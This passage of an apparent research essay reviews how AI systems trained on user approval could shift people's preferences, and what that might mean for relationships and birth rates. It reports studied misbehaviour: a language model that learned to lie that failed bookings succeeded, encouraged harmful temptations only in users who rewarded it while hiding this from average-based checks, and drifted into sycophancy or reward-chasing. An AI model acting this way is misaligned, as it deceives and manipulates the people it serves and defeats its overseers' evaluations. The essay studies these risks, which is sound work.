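In words, an action can change the person, and the changed person may then score the same events differently.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to normal. His scores depend on his state of mind:

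| | Bob as he is now | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Leave him alone | 10 | −100 |
| Show him conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's scores, using whatever state of mind he is in at each step:

total = R_θ₀(first step) + R_θ₁(second step) + R_θ₂(third step) + …

An AI trained to satisfy people could change what they want in roughly the way that recommender systems do when they learn to maximise clicks over time. Each click depends on what the user wants at that moment, so a system can get more clicks by changing what the user wants.

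1. At the first step Bob is still himself and hates what he sees, so showing him conspiracy theories costs 100.
2. At the second step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores more of the same at 100. The total is now 0, while leaving him alone twice would have earned 20.
3. At the third step he adds another 100. The total is 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone.

Over *H* steps, the conspiracy theories earn 100*H* − 200 and leaving Bob alone earns 10*H*. Influencing him therefore earns more whenever the system plans more than two steps ahead, and over ten steps it earns 800 compared with 100. By Bob's present standards, those ten steps of influence would score −1,000.

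Carroll and colleagues argue that the scores don't establish that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because adding them together assumes that both versions of Bob use the same scale, which is doubtful. Bob might also say that he would have given the first step −1,000 if he had known that ten steps depended on it. But the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

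The example is not a clean case of preference shaping, because becoming a conspiracy theorist is largely a change of belief. In the model, a state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because the methods developers use to learn what people want cannot reliably separate them. Carroll and colleagues would rather treat changes of belief separately where possible. The incentive would be the same if Bob had instead acquired a new preference, such as a taste for quiet evenings.

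### Scoring everything by the first preferences

An obvious repair is to use Bob's original standards throughout:

total = R_θ₀(first step) + R_θ₀(second step) + R_θ₀(third step) + …

The system then gains nothing from changing what Bob later wants, so it doesn't try to. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he stopped believing them by chance, it would try to draw him back in, because his new objections would not count. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year might not help, since after a year with the system he would probably ask for more of the same.

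Someone might start using a chatbot for therapy with unhealthy habits of thought that they approve of. The chatbot could keep encouraging those habits even if the person would otherwise have begun to question them.

Scoring an AI by a person's original preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet but has never tried. His assistant can get him to start, and by his original preferences it should. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores every further step at −10. The assistant keeps him writing anyway, because only his original preferences count towards its score.

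### Eight ways of keeping score

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose standards they use.

| Notion | Standards used to score each step | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at that step | Changing the person can pay, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's standards at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing, so changing Bob pays even over a single step |
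| Initial reward | The person's standards at the start | Lock-in, and Derek's misery |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards the person would have developed without the AI | Gives no credit for helping someone develop further, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current standards, but the AI must leave them to develop as they would have without it | Often leaves the AI with nothing useful to do |
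| Myopic reward | Current standards, looking one step ahead | Ignores later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set of standards that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still move the person away from those standards |
| ParetoUD | Every set of standards the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, allows the AI to influence someone only if no version of that person would consider the result worse than having no AI. The other seven notions can all fail this test. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that cannot be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. But the two Bobs disagree so completely that only leaving Bob alone passes the test, and a rule this cautious could forbid much of what people want from a tutor or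 a therapist.

A cleverer formula would probably not solve the problem, as another of the paper's examples shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge now but will be glad of it once she has more energy. Her scores are identical to Bob's, with the nudge in place of the conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike, so distinguishing them requires a judgement from outside the model about which version of a person has authority.

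### Would a shorter planning horizon help?

A system that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, because 20 is more than 0. Shortening the horizon also puts some kinds of influence out of reach. If changing someone's mind takes ten conversations, training that treats each conversation separately can't teach a system to plan this.

A longer planning horizon can give an AI more reason to change what a person wants. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases in which the person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a long enough horizon always makes the change worthwhile. For example, if changing someone loses 1,000 points of reward but then earns one extra point per step, the AI makes up the loss after 1,000 steps.

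However, a short horizon encourages influence that brings an immediate reward. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes users distrust the site later. A system with a longer horizon would avoid clickbait because it would take the later distrust into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A system with a short horizon would also keep showing Bob conspiracy theories if he already liked them.

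A short horizon also doesn't help if people give their scores afterwards. Even when people rate a single chatbot answer, that answer can affect the rating by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human judgements has this weakness, and they compare this method to final reward.

### What have trained systems learned to do?

These results show which behaviour would score best, but a real training process might never find it. The early evidence that it can comes from simulations. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues tested several recommender systems on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model. A recommender that learned to maximise long-term engagement pulled the users' preferences towards a single spot, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. When the recommendations were random, preferences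 stayed more varied and drifted the other way. Carroll and colleagues built the malleability into the users, so the experiment provides little evidence about how malleable people are, but it does show that a system can learn to exploit malleability where it exists.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues did something similar with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that already had safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a flight with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and the model learned to encourage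 these temptations in users who rewarded it for doing so.

Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. The training also barely changed the model's results on standard tests of toxicity and flattery. A company that looked only at averages could easily miss the problem.

The obvious safeguards worked badly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the trained model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

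This is good evidence that the model learned to manipulate users, but weaker evidence that it learned to shape their preferences. It mostly exploited wishes the simulated users already had, in conversations of one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, which should have increased the incentive to influence users. Harmful behaviour did not increase much, probably because the training became unstable, so the central prediction about long horizons remains untested in their language models.

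In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported a test with real users. They trained one model to predict which chatbot messages users would react to with a heart emoji. They then trained versions of the chatbot to write messages that scored well with that model, as well as on helpfulness and safety. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

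| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and the gains were largest in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began saying goodbye for no reason, sometimes in one message after another. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to receive a heart.

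The goodbyes are good evidence that training produces whatever behavior increases the signal, because nobody at Meta wanted them. They are also evidence against the idea that such training always makes chatbots keep people hooked, since a chatbot that ends conversations early does the opposite. Han and colleagues measured what users reacted to but did not check whether users came to want anything different. Hearts were also rare, and the 28% increase raised them from about 1 to about 1.3 per thousand messages.

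### How training produces flattery

The best-studied effect of training language models on approval is sycophancy, a tendency to affirm what a user believes even when the facts or good judgement are against it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering to be reliable (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it worse. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In an idealised version of this process, the new probability of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is proportional to

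(old probability of *y*) × exp(*β* × reward of *y*),

where *β* measures how hard the training pushes. If all answers that agree with the user's mistake earn the same reward, and all answers that correct it earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(*β* × gap), where the gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting.

Suppose a model agrees with a certain mistake 40% of the time, and agreement gets 0.5 more reward than correction. Training raises the share of agreeing answers to 64% with *β* = 2 and to 83% with *β* = 4. If correction gets 0.5 more reward instead, training with *β* = 2 lowers the share to 20%. A model that initially almost never agrees with the mistake changes very little under moderate pressure.

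Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in existing reward models. They took questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the model's own answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They also had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and corrected the user more often on the rest. Selecting for higher scores can therefore make a model more honest or less honest, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against taking the result to mean that RLHF always increases sycophancy.

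The bias starts with the people who compare the answers. They may find agreement more supportive, or they may share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions. If they are right, training on users' ratings should produce more flattery than training on ratings from independent raters.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In that model, the AI cannot represent honesty and agreement separately, so biased feedback teaches it that people reward agreement.

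Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a model agrees with something false. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the model as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The penalty would require a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a user only implies an opinion. It would also do little for questions of taste. If the couple with one child ask whether they would enjoy life more with a second, there may be no false belief to penalise, so the assistant can agree with whichever answer they seem to favour.

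Sycophancy is therefore closer to lock-in than to what happened to Bob. It affirms the opinions people already hold, which may strengthen those opinions but doesn't require changing them.

### From one user to a population

A company can use the same model to talk to millions of people, so if the model learns in training how to influence one user, it can apply the same methods to all of them. The incentive also applies to a population, since a system that earns more approval from each user it changes would earn more from a population it had changed. But preferences would drift across a population only under several further conditions, which the argument about Bob does not establish.

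The changes would have to push people in roughly the same direction, which flattery mostly doesn't do. If 60 of 100 undecided couples lean towards stopping at one child and 40 towards having another, an assistant that agrees with all of them could make both groups more certain without changing the number of births. The simulated recommenders, however, pulled different users towards the same preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2022 that this could happen in practice if some tastes are easier to satisfy, for instance because there is more content for them. A company could also choose the direction. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that systems that know each user well might gradually move them all towards preferences with commercial or political value.

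The changes would also have to last. Bob recovers as soon as the system leaves him alone, and a heart on a message may reflect only a passing mood. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Ratings and clicks probably reflect mostly short-term wants, while a lasting decline in people's wish to run their own affairs or have children would involve the deeper layers. Kanwal and Tran point out that repeated small choices can become commitments, but the experiments on AI training have not followed anyone long enough to show whether this happens.

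The DR-MDP models one person and one AI, leaving out the friends, parents and rival chatbots that could undo the AI's influence or spread it. If a system with 100 million users changed only the most susceptible 2%, it would change two million people, but the average would hardly move unless others copied them. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which simple automated agents encouraged cooperation between selected pairs of people in a network, and cooperation rose across the whole network. Carroll and colleagues think their model could be extended to a society by letting θ stand for its combined preferences. Someone would then have to decide how to weigh different people against each other, as well as each person's earlier and later selves.

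Even if people's preferences changed lastingly in the same direction, this might not disempower anyone. Training on approval favours tastes that are easy for the system to satisfy, and some of those, such as a liking for cheerful messages, have no obvious bearing on who runs society or how many children people have. The argument holds only if the tastes that are easiest to satisfy compete with governing, working or raising a family. This is plausible if a chatbot offers company at any hour, but much less so if it has learned to end conversations.

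## Are AI systems already changing what people value?

Researchers know much more about how AI changes opinions than about how it changes values, partly because opinions are easier to test. A participant can rate a policy, discuss it with a chatbot for 15 minutes and rate it again. A lasting change in how much people want company, children or control over their own lives would take far longer to detect.

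### Opinions move quickly and mostly move back

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent experiments, with 18,978 conversations. For most of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then an AI model or a human tried to persuade them in a text conversation. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than these debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

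The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were bad at spotting false claims.

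Five to ten months later, 2,782 of the participants rated the proposals again:

| Persuader | Shift straight after the conversation | Shift 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (too small to tell from zero) |

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reported that 36–42% of the effect of talking to an older model, GPT-4o, remained after one month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, almost none of it would have remained after ten months. The two experiments differ in other ways, but together they suggest that most of the shift disappears fairly soon and a small part lasts much longer.

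The AI persuaded people by giving them information, so it probably changed their beliefs more than their values. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which AI changed people's moral stances, which would be closer to a change in values.

AI can also get people to act without changing their minds much. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions. These conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a neutral chat. The AI versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So the AI mostly got people to act on preferences they already had. The researchers recorded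 signatures right after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether people stayed more active.

Acting a certain way could still change people's preferences later. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people valued an option more after choosing it, mainly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. The debating study's final experiment found no sign of this with charitable donations. AI persuaded people to give an extra 21 pence of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither effect was detectable when the same people had a new chance to donate about four and a half months later.

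### Asking a chatbot what is right

People also ask chatbots about questions of value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of what happens when they do, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors also helped write the paper that introduced the idea of gradual disempowerment.

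They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their values, or their actions go against those values. Their example is a resident deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince the resident that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above the wildlife they care about, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

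A transcript rarely shows someone's values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as routine technical work. A more capable one then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of distortion.

| What might be distorted | What counts as severe | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
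| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | about 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | about 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | about 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

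Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 in which it could severely distort someone's beliefs. But because the estimate counts conversations, it could reflect many people having one such conversation each or a few people having hundreds. The grading, which was done by a model, is also rough. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, which is a generous standard on a four-level scale.

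Most of the users whose value judgements were at risk had asked for a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative. They seldom argued with the answer. In its summary of the research, Anthropic describes people voluntarily giving up their judgement and Claude going along with it, which is close to disempowerment by consent within a single conversation.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics cannot be the whole explanation. However, the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Better models also make fewer simple mistakes, so a larger share of the feedback may now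 concern personal conversations. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more approval than average. Approval was below average when there were signs that a user's value judgements or actions had actually been distorted. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and regretted it immediately. People who had adopted false beliefs kept rating their conversations highly, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

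Training on such ratings could therefore reward distortion for the same reasons it can reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. They picked the answer it scored highest from as many as 32, and this changed the rate of disempowering answers very little. The model's scoring was therefore less of a problem than raw approval would have been, but it did little to discourage such answers.

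The study looks at each conversation separately, so it cannot show whether anyone's values changed or whether a change lasted. Its definition would also miss a gradual change in values, the kind that matters most for preference drift, because it counts a value judgement as distorted only if it departs from the person's own values. If the couple with one child had gradually come to value quiet evenings over a larger family, their judgements would match their new values, so the study would not count them as distorted.

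### Stopping for two weeks

Taking AI away from people can show whether it has changed their preferences. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for work and other practical tasks. They randomly assigned some to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked the main services.

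The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely, by about a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the others. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things, such as recipes, that they would normally have asked ChatGPT for. They spent no more or less time working, and their mood and general well-being did not change measurably.

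This looks more like a response to an incentive than a change in taste. ChatGPT may have removed reasons to talk to someone. If AI had made people want less company, they would probably not have started seeking it again within two weeks. But the participants had all accepted $40 a week to stop using ChatGPT, and anyone who had become very attached to AI would have been more likely to refuse.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after people were free to use AI again. Those who had gone without it also said they were using it less, but the logs that some of them shared showed no significant difference from the other group, so it is unclear whether they had actually cut back. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just managed two weeks without AI may feel better about their social lives for that reason alone.

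*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite change by giving people more of a particular kind of AI. For three weeks, participants discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. A fourth group used none of these versions. The full sample was 1,364 people.

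By the end, people using the affirming version were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), but they spent just as much time with other people and were no less intellectually humble. The surveys ended when the three-week trial did, so it does not show whether the effects lasted.

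In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without being told which was which. About 55% chose to continue with the affirming version, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. People might turn to friends and family less in the long run if they start to seem like hard work by comparison, but three weeks was not long enough for that to happen.

### Wanting without liking

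People can want something more while enjoying it less, as some gamblers do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether AI companionship has this effect. They changed the internal activity of a Llama model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to very eager for a relationship. They assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

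At first, people found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly versions less engaging than before and the colder ones more so. Yet people with friendly versions felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness rose over the month with every version, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

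Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by how their own answers changed:

| | Wanted the AI more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Some of the 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less had talked to the cold versions, so friendliness did not cause all of these cases. The researchers estimate that friendliness caused about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 if the conversations were also about emotional subjects. Moderate friendliness had the strongest effects, and typical models released in 2025 were closer to that level than to either extreme.

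Using a friendly AI for a month had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. But it led them to see the AI as more of a friend and less of a tool, and made them slightly more likely to believe that AI systems in general are conscious.

The greater desire for AI companionship comes closest to a new preference in these trials. But Kirk and colleagues measured it at the end of the month of daily conversations, so it may have faded afterward. A separate group who talked to the AI only once showed no effect a month later.

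Other trials give less reason to think that chatbots create dependence. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

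In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. On average, participants became slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. The trial had no comparison group that went without AI, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot, but lonely people may have used it more. The final survey came at the end of the four weeks, so the trial does not show whether these changes lasted.

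The clearest reports of changed desires come from *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), a much smaller study that followed 16 young adults who had romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationships improved their well-being, taught them social skills and gave them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also said they had become less interested in romance with people. The study shows that such a change can accompany AI romance, but with so few participants and no comparison group, it can't show how common the change is or whether AI caused it.

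### Are people becoming more alike?

If many people take advice from the same model, their opinions could converge. Suppose each person moves a fraction *k* of the way from their own opinion *x* towards the AI's opinion *a*:

new opinion = (1 − *k*)*x* + *ka*.

The difference between any two people then shrinks by the fraction *k*. If one person thinks three children is ideal, another thinks one is, and both move 10% of the way towards an AI's ideal of one, their ideals become 2.8 and 1. An AI that flattered both people by agreeing with each would leave the gap unchanged.

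There is some evidence that AI can make people's work more alike. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2024 studies as evidence of this, one by Anderson and colleagues on creative ideas and one by Padmakumar and He on writing. They also cite a 2023 study in which Jakesch and colleagues found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text.

If people who use AI produce similar work, that is weak evidence that they have similar tastes. Two applicants might use the same chatbot to write nearly identical letters but want different jobs. To test whether AI changes people's tastes, researchers would have to let them write or choose with it for a while, then take it away and see whether their unaided choices had become more alike.

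### Small effects over a long time

The longest follow-up in these studies is ten months, and the longest trials of daily use lasted four weeks. Gradual disempowerment could take decades. Effects this small would matter over such a period mainly if they accumulated.

AI's remaining effect on political opinions was an estimated 1.9 points, with a range from 0.4 to 3.3. The experiments do not show how such effects combine over many conversations. If each persuasive conversation had the same remaining effect and the effects accumulated, ten would move someone 19 points. If later conversations only repeated the effect of the first, the total would stay near 2. Conversations that pushed in different directions might cancel out.

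The trials may also have studied people at the wrong age. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that people form their core values early in life and that a society's values change as younger generations replace older ones. The average participant in Fang and colleagues' trial was about 40. If Inglehart is right, AI could barely change the values of people that age and still greatly change those of children who grow up asking it for advice.

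## Could AI lower birth rates, and how far would numbers fall?

Young people who grow up with AI may want partners and children less than their parents did. AI could also change birth rates even if preferences stay the same, because raising a child usually takes a partner, an income and a lot of time, and AI may affect all three. Some of these effects would lower births and others would raise them. Researchers have measured very few of them directly, so most of the evidence comes from surveys of AI companion use and studies of earlier technologies.

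### Chatbots instead of partners

Someone who is happy with an AI partner might stop looking for a human one. Estimates of how many people use AI this way depend heavily on what a survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Match (2025), a dating company, released a survey with the Kinsey Institute in which 16% of single Americans said they had used AI as a romantic companion. YPulse's *Dating app Match reports nearly half of Gen Z have already used* puts the figure at 33% for Gen Z singles. But according to Alice 96.5's *Does an A.I. Boyfriend or Girlfriend Count as Cheating?*, Match's question covered any companionship or emotional support that a partner would normally give, so someone who asked ChatGPT for sympathy after a bad date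 might have said yes.

Match Group's *AI is everywhere romance is still off limits* reports a lower figure, based on a narrower question. In the previous three months, 12% of singles aged 18 to 24 had tried a companion app, mostly out of boredom. Two in five singles under 40 would refuse to date someone who used one, as would 51% of women aged 18 to 24. This stigma probably keeps some people away from companions, but it could also make it harder for users to find a human partner.

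People in relationships use companions too. *Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) found that 15% of dating, engaged and married young adults in the United States regularly chatted with an AI that simulated a romantic partner. Half of these users wished their real partner behaved more like the AI, and their relationships were less stable than other people's. A heading in the report says that companions "decrease the stability" of relationships, but the survey questioned people only once, so it cannot show that companions were the cause. Willoughby and colleagues acknowledge that unhappy partners may be more likely to turn to AI. Two institutes that promote marriage published the report. Axios' *Match Group says singles want AI help* (2026) reports that 7% of Americans in the Pew survey said chatbots hurt their relationships and 6% said they helped.

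None of these surveys followed people to see whether they married or had children, and researchers have yet to show that companions reduce births anywhere. (China's government is worried enough to have restricted them anyway, according to Dupré (2026), in *China Is Cracking Down on AI Companions*.) A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose companions led a share *s* of young people to give up on parenthood, and that these people would otherwise have had as many children as everyone else. Then

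new TFR = old TFR × (1 − *s*).

A TFR of 1.6 would fall to 1.54 if *s* were 4%, and to 1.36 if *s* were 15%. Both values of *s* overstate the effect of today's companions, because many users have partners and others would have stayed single without AI. For a country's TFR to fall from 1.6 to South Korea's 0.8 this way, companions would have to keep half of all young people from having children.

AI might also lower births among couples by making their free time more enjoyable. The couple with the quiet evenings went from two children to one when the value of an hour of leisure rose from two points to three, and AI entertainment could have the same effect. Nobody has measured this. The closest evidence comes from the studies of the iPhone and of teenage births, but they mostly concern women under 25, many of whom had not planned their pregnancies.

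### Jobs, robots and marriage

People often postpone having children when their work is insecure, and AI may be making it harder for young people to get established. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and a slight effect on overall unemployment. These workers are at the age when many people look for a partner. If they find steady work a few years later, though, they may just have children later.

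For evidence on births, researchers have to look at industrial robots. Anelli, Giuntella and Stella (2021), in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, compared 741 local labour markets in the United States between 2005 and 2016. Some places had long specialised in industries, such as car-making, that went on to install many robots. Local troubles might have affected both robots and families, so the researchers predicted each industry's use of robots from what the same industry did in Europe. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots had these effects:

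| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Marriage rate | −1% (too small to tell from zero) |
| Divorces | +9% |
| Couples living together unmarried | +10% |
| Birth rate among married women | −12% |
| Birth rate among unmarried women | +15% |
| Overall birth rate | No change |

Robots reduced men's employment and earnings more than women's. Anelli and colleagues suggest that this made men less attractive as husbands and led some couples to live together without marrying. Robots changed the families that children were born into much more than the number of children. This pattern may not repeat with AI. Adserà (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence and fertility*, a review of AI's possible effects, that when earlier industrial decline reduced births among less educated couples, a rise in teenage births sometimes made up for it. This is less likely now because so few teenagers have children.

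Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz (2023), in *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, looked for similar effects in Germany, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Czechia and Poland. They found few, and most were small. Total fertility changed significantly only in Italy, where 100 more robots per 10,000 workers would have lowered it by about 0.12 children per woman. That result passes only a lenient statistical test, one that a tenth of estimates would pass by chance if robots had no effect. Six of the 35 estimates in their basic comparison pass it, and two of those six show births rising. Robots tended to lower births more in regions with more manufacturing or less educated populations, but France, Czechia and Poland did not fit the pattern consistently.

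AI may also affect different workers than robots did. Robots mainly replaced men in factories, but in an International Monetary Fund report that Adserà cites, women and more educated workers are more likely to have jobs that AI can affect. The report predicts that AI will help many of these workers rather than replace them. If AI reduced women's wages relative to men's, Becker's model would predict more births, because mothers would lose less pay by spending time on children. But in a review that Matysiak and colleagues cite, temporary contracts reduced births more when women held them than when men did, which is a reason to doubt that prediction. The evidence from robots therefore doesn't settle whether AI's effect on jobs will raise or lower births.

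### Would people stop having children who had no job to look forward to?

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, expects AI to take over so much work that people will be reluctant to have children who would grow up to be unemployed. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) reports this as his main reason for predicting a population collapse.

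The argument is plausible for parents who hope to see their children succeed in a career. But in Becker's model, expensive schooling is one of the main reasons for small families. If a degree no longer led to a better job, parents might stop paying for years of tutoring, and each child would cost less to raise. A Korean couple who can afford to prepare only one child for the university entrance exam could then afford two. Parents in rich countries also stopped depending on their children's earnings long ago, and most still wanted children. No study has tested how birth rates change when parents expect machines to do their children's work.

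A government that no longer needed workers or taxpayers might also stop helping parents. This would be cruel to the families who rely on that help, but it might lower the birth rate less than one would expect. Geruso and Spears (2023) note in *With a Whimper* that Sweden spends twice the share of its national income on family benefits that the United States does, yet both had a fertility rate of 1.70 in 2019.

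### How AI could raise births

AI could lower the cost of raising children by saving parents time. Adserà describes a survey in which 65 AI experts in Japan and the United Kingdom estimated that, on average, machines could take over 39% of the time spent on unpaid domestic work within ten years, with 44% for housework and 28% for care. For a parent who earns $30 an hour and spends 1,000 hours a year looking after a child, saving 28% of those hours would be worth $8,400 a year. But these are experts' guesses, and parents might not spend the time on another child. When household appliances saved women a great deal of work in the twentieth century, many women took paid jobs.

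In *16 Fertility Scenarios* on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson suggests two larger changes. Robot nannies could do most of the work of raising children, if people came to approve of them. Or AI could take nearly every other job and leave parenting as one of the few meaningful things people were reluctant to hand over. One reader liked the idea of robot nannies but thought robot spouses might be much easier to build, in which case fertility would crash within a generation.

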